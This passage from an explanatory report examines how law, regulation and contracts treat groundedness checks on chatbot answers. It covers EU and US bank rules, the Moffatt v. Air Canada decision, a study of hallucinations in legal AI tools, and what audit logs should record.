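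None of the four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the accuracy duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the same dates for the other high-risk requirements.

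AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendment did not postpone the duties for systems that talk directly to people. A customer-service chatbot in the EU must therefore already make clear that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious, but the Act does not require it to show that its answers follow the company's documents.

### US bank supervision

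SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter, was the main US guidance on checking bank models from 2011 until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve developed SR 11-7 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks.

The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 covers statistical models and non-generative AI, but excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that cites SR 11-7 as its reason for grounding a language-model chatbot is relying on withdrawn guidance.

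Banks still have to control these systems. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). However, regulators can act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

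Under the guidance, an encoder such as LettuceDetect plausibly counts as a model because it turns text into probabilities and generates no text. The language model that writes the answers does not count, and neither does an LLM judge that checks them. A large bank that follows the guidance would generally validate the encoder before first use and monitor it afterwards. If the bank bought the encoder, it would also study the vendor's design, development data and test results, even if the vendor kept its code secret. The same steps make sense for an LLM judge, because its performance also varies widely with the type of document.

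The guidance also describes "outcomes analysis," which, unlike a groundedness check, compares a model's output with what actually happened. By analogy, a chatbot that quotes an outdated fee could pass a groundedness check against the old fee schedule but would fail a comparison with the fee the bank charged.

#### New questions from examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed part of the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that earlier rules called AI, a name change that follows an executive order. It divides the subject into sixteen components, including human review, data governance, testing, and documentation and auditability, but none is groundedness. A bank could offer a groundedness check as evidence under several components, but the framework creates no new regulatory expectations for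 banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The OCC links the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same logic, a chatbot that tells customers what they owe needs a stricter check than one that summarises internal memos.

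Morrison Foerster's summary also mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An average groundedness score would barely change if one answer in 10,000 gave a customer the wrong deadline for disputing a fraudulent payment.

Regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

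The federal agencies also announced in April that they would formally request information on banks' use of AI. Such a request imposes no rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. A bank may therefore have to explain how it controls its chatbot's answers even though no rule prescribes a particular control.

### Financial advice, medicine and voluntary guidance

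Financial firms must follow the rules on customer communications even when a chatbot writes the message. In the US, Rule 2210 of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for securities firms, requires communications to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading statements. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms' communications to be fair, clear and not misleading.

Neither regulator's standard mentions groundedness, and a grounded answer may not be enough to meet it. Rule 2210 also forbids firms to omit a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading. Suppose a fund's documents describe a 6% yield and a 5% exit fee. If a customer asks what the fund would earn over one year, an answer that gives only the yield is grounded but could break the rule.

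US medical law comes closer to requiring the evidence itself. Software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in its guidance.

Showing the relevant passage from a treatment guideline helps meet the condition but may not be enough, because the clinician also needs to know why the software applied that guideline to the patient. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

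The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to naming groundedness, but its guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination, as a risk. The term includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, which would cover an answer that contradicts its retrieved passages. NIST also suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use.

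### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can be liable when its chatbot contradicts its website, as a dispute over two Air Canada tickets shows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reproduces part of the chatbot's reply. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that excluded requests made after travel.

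Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after the trip. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outward flight and $845.38 for the return, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

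Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation. This required Moffatt to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The tribunal found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything there.

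Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. The airline's defence based on its tariff also failed because it never produced the relevant text. On 14 February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

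A detector that compared the reply with the linked page could have caught the conflict before Moffatt saw the reply. The faulty span would be "or have already travelled", and the evidence against it would be the page's rule on completed travel.

#### What the decision does not establish

The tribunal's standard was reasonable care to make statements accurate and not misleading. It did not specify what care would have been enough, and it did not require companies to check chatbot answers against their documents. A groundedness check could help a company show that it took care, but it would not be conclusive. If the page had been wrong and the chatbot had copied it faithfully, the answer would have been grounded, but by the tribunal's reasoning the airline would still have been responsible for it.

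The decision also provides little evidence about language models. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the reply may well have been scripted. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

The Moffatt decision has little legal weight, and Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow. The tribunal never saw the tariff, so the decision also does not settle whether a clear contract term would protect another company.

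### Internal policies and supplier contracts

Where the law sets no specific rule, a business can set one in its own policy. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework describes how a bank may document a system's purpose before deployment, including the data it may use, the actions it may take and when human review is needed. In that document, a bank could require its chatbot to answer questions about fees only from the current fee schedule, and require the system to block any answer that contradicts the schedule. An auditor can then test groundedness as a written requirement, even though the bank set it itself.

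To be enforceable, a contract in which a supplier promises a hallucination rate below 2% should also specify the test questions, who labels the errors, whether reasonable inferences count as hallucinations, and whether the rate is the percentage of answers or of claims. For the free-trial answer alone, the rate is 100% of answers but 60% of claims.

#### Citations that do not support the claim

Exact wording can matter a great deal, as in LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations. In a Stanford-led study, Magesh and colleagues tested the company's tool and two from Thomson Reuters with 202 questions they wrote, and they registered their plan in advance. Some questions asked about general legal doctrine, some about a particular jurisdiction or period, and some about simple facts, while others contained a false premise.

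The researchers scored each answer separately for correctness and groundedness. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source for a key claim that the source did not support. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, which answered without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

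Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at equal rates, but Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, either declining to answer or citing no support. Excluding incomplete responses, more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses were hallucinated, compared with about 20% for Lexis+ AI. A business that compares only overall hallucination rates could therefore choose a tool that rarely gives a usable answer.

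Misgrounded answers are a particular risk for lawyers because a working link makes a claim look verified. In one example, Westlaw's tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement they do not contain. A program that only confirmed that the cited rules exist would miss this error, but comparing the answer with their text could catch it. Lawyers remain responsible whether or not the error is caught. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, lawyers who sign a court filing certify that their legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a reasonable case for changing it.

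Both companies disputed what the study showed. Thomson Reuters did not give the researchers access to its Westlaw tool at first, and objected when they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, because that product was built for a different purpose. It then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI. The company reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable linked citations, not perfect answers.

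These replies are compatible with the results. The researchers chose to include difficult questions, so their rates may be higher than those in everyday use. A link can also lead to a real case that does not support the claim. The figures describe the tools as they were in 2024.

### What makes a document a usable standard

An approved document gives a business a fixed text to check answers against. If a customer asks about a fee in March and the bank changes it in April, the bank can still establish which version applied in March. An auditor can repeat the check a year later with the same text. Public information provides no such fixed text, because web pages change and search results vary.

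An approved document should also have an owner. The team that runs the chatbot has to correct it if it misstates a policy, and the department that approved the policy has to act if the policy itself is wrong. Without this division, each side can blame the other for a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues treat groundedness as traceability, so every claim in an answer should be traceable to the supplied context. Their method traces claims only as far as the retrieved passage. For the record to be useful in an audit, the business must also connect that passage to an approved version of the document and to the person responsible for it. The OCC framework, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, has similar elements, including an inventory that may link a system's permitted uses to ownership and provenance.

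The Air Canada case shows that when a company publishes the same rule in two places, the two versions can conflict. The airline told Moffatt that it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, which suggests that it maintained the chatbot's text separately from the web page. A RAG system that retrieves the page for each question would remove the second copy, although the model could still misread the page.

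### What a marked span adds to an audit record

Suppose an auditor asks why the free-trial chatbot withheld an answer. If the log contains only a score of 0.32 and a threshold of 0.7, the auditor can confirm that the system followed its settings but not that the answer was wrong. With a marked span and its evidence, the log could contain the following entry, in which the document version, action and decision are invented:

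| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Faulty text | "verification is not required", characters 34 to 61 |
| Label | Contradicted |
| Evidence | *s*₁, which requires identity verification before activation |
| Document | Free-trial policy, version 7 |
| Detector | Name, version and settings |
| Action | Answer withheld and sent to a support agent |
| Reviewer's decision | Error confirmed |

The auditor can now compare two short pieces of text without having to trust the detector. The reviewer's decisions also give the business labelled examples for estimating the detector's rate of false alarms. If many entries cite *s*₁, the business may find that the sentence is badly worded and rewrite it.

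For a baseless claim, such as the one about email support, the log has to include all the context the model received, not just the document's name, because the search component may have retrieved only part of the document. The business also has to keep a sample of the answers that passed.

Keeping all this text creates a privacy problem, because customers' questions and the retrieved records can contain account details or medical histories. Morrison Foerster lists data minimisation, retention and deletion among the privacy considerations in the OCC framework. A business can reduce the problem by storing each document version once, referring to it by number and deleting personal details that the audit does not need. But when the retrieved text is a patient's record, removing personal details may also remove evidence the audit needs.

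### Objections to using documents as the standard

#### Approved documents can be wrong

The Moffatt decision is an official document, but it contains two addition errors. Moffatt's two tickets cost $1,640.36, but the tribunal gave the sum as $1,630.36. It also added the parts of the reduced outward fare, $380, $62.12 and $22.11, and got $474.23 instead of $464.23. Each error lowered the award by $10, so by the tribunal's own method the damages should have been $670.88 instead of $650.88.

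A chatbot that says the tribunal awarded $650.88 is correct, and its answer is grounded in the decision. But if a user asks what the damages should have been under the tribunal's method, the correct answer is $670.88, which appears nowhere in the decision. A checker that looks for matching figures would still accept $650.88 and might reject $670.88.

The same kind of mistake could be dangerous in medicine. If an approved dosing table contains a wrong figure, a strict groundedness check will pass answers that repeat it and flag answers that give the safe dose. With central control, a single correction to the table fixes all later answers once somebody notices the error. Until then, every user who asks about that dose may receive the wrong one. A business can lower this risk by periodically comparing its documents with outside sources and reporting any differences to the documents' owner.

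#### Useful information can be lost

Rejecting every unsupported claim, even a true one, is reasonable for contract terms but can remove helpful advice. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a text message that requests a password. If the retrieved passages cover only fees, a strict check would block the advice not to reply.

In the cardiology test by Masimov and colleagues, about one in seven claims flagged on the first pass followed another source or a different version of the guideline. Some of those claims may have been good advice, but a hospital that has adopted one guideline may still want its staff to follow it.

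A business could respond by blocking contradictions and treating baseless claims more leniently, for example by sending them to a reviewer or checking them against a second approved source. This requires a detector that can distinguish the two, and RT4CHART's low recall on contradictions shows that this is difficult. If a detector labels a contradicted claim as baseless, the more lenient rule could let it through.

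#### A passing score can create false assurance

Staff may read an answer less carefully if a detector has flagged no problems in it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. A groundedness score could make the bias worse if staff treat it as a measure of truth, completeness or compliance.

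In the OCC framework, Morrison Foerster distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. If staff review only the answers that a detector flags, customers receive all the others without human approval, including any errors the detector missed. A business that calls this human review of its chatbot's answers overstates its control.

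Using the same supplier for the chatbot, the detector and the reported score creates a further risk. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank can still apply the principle here by having people outside the project label a random sample of answers and compare their labels with the supplier's score.
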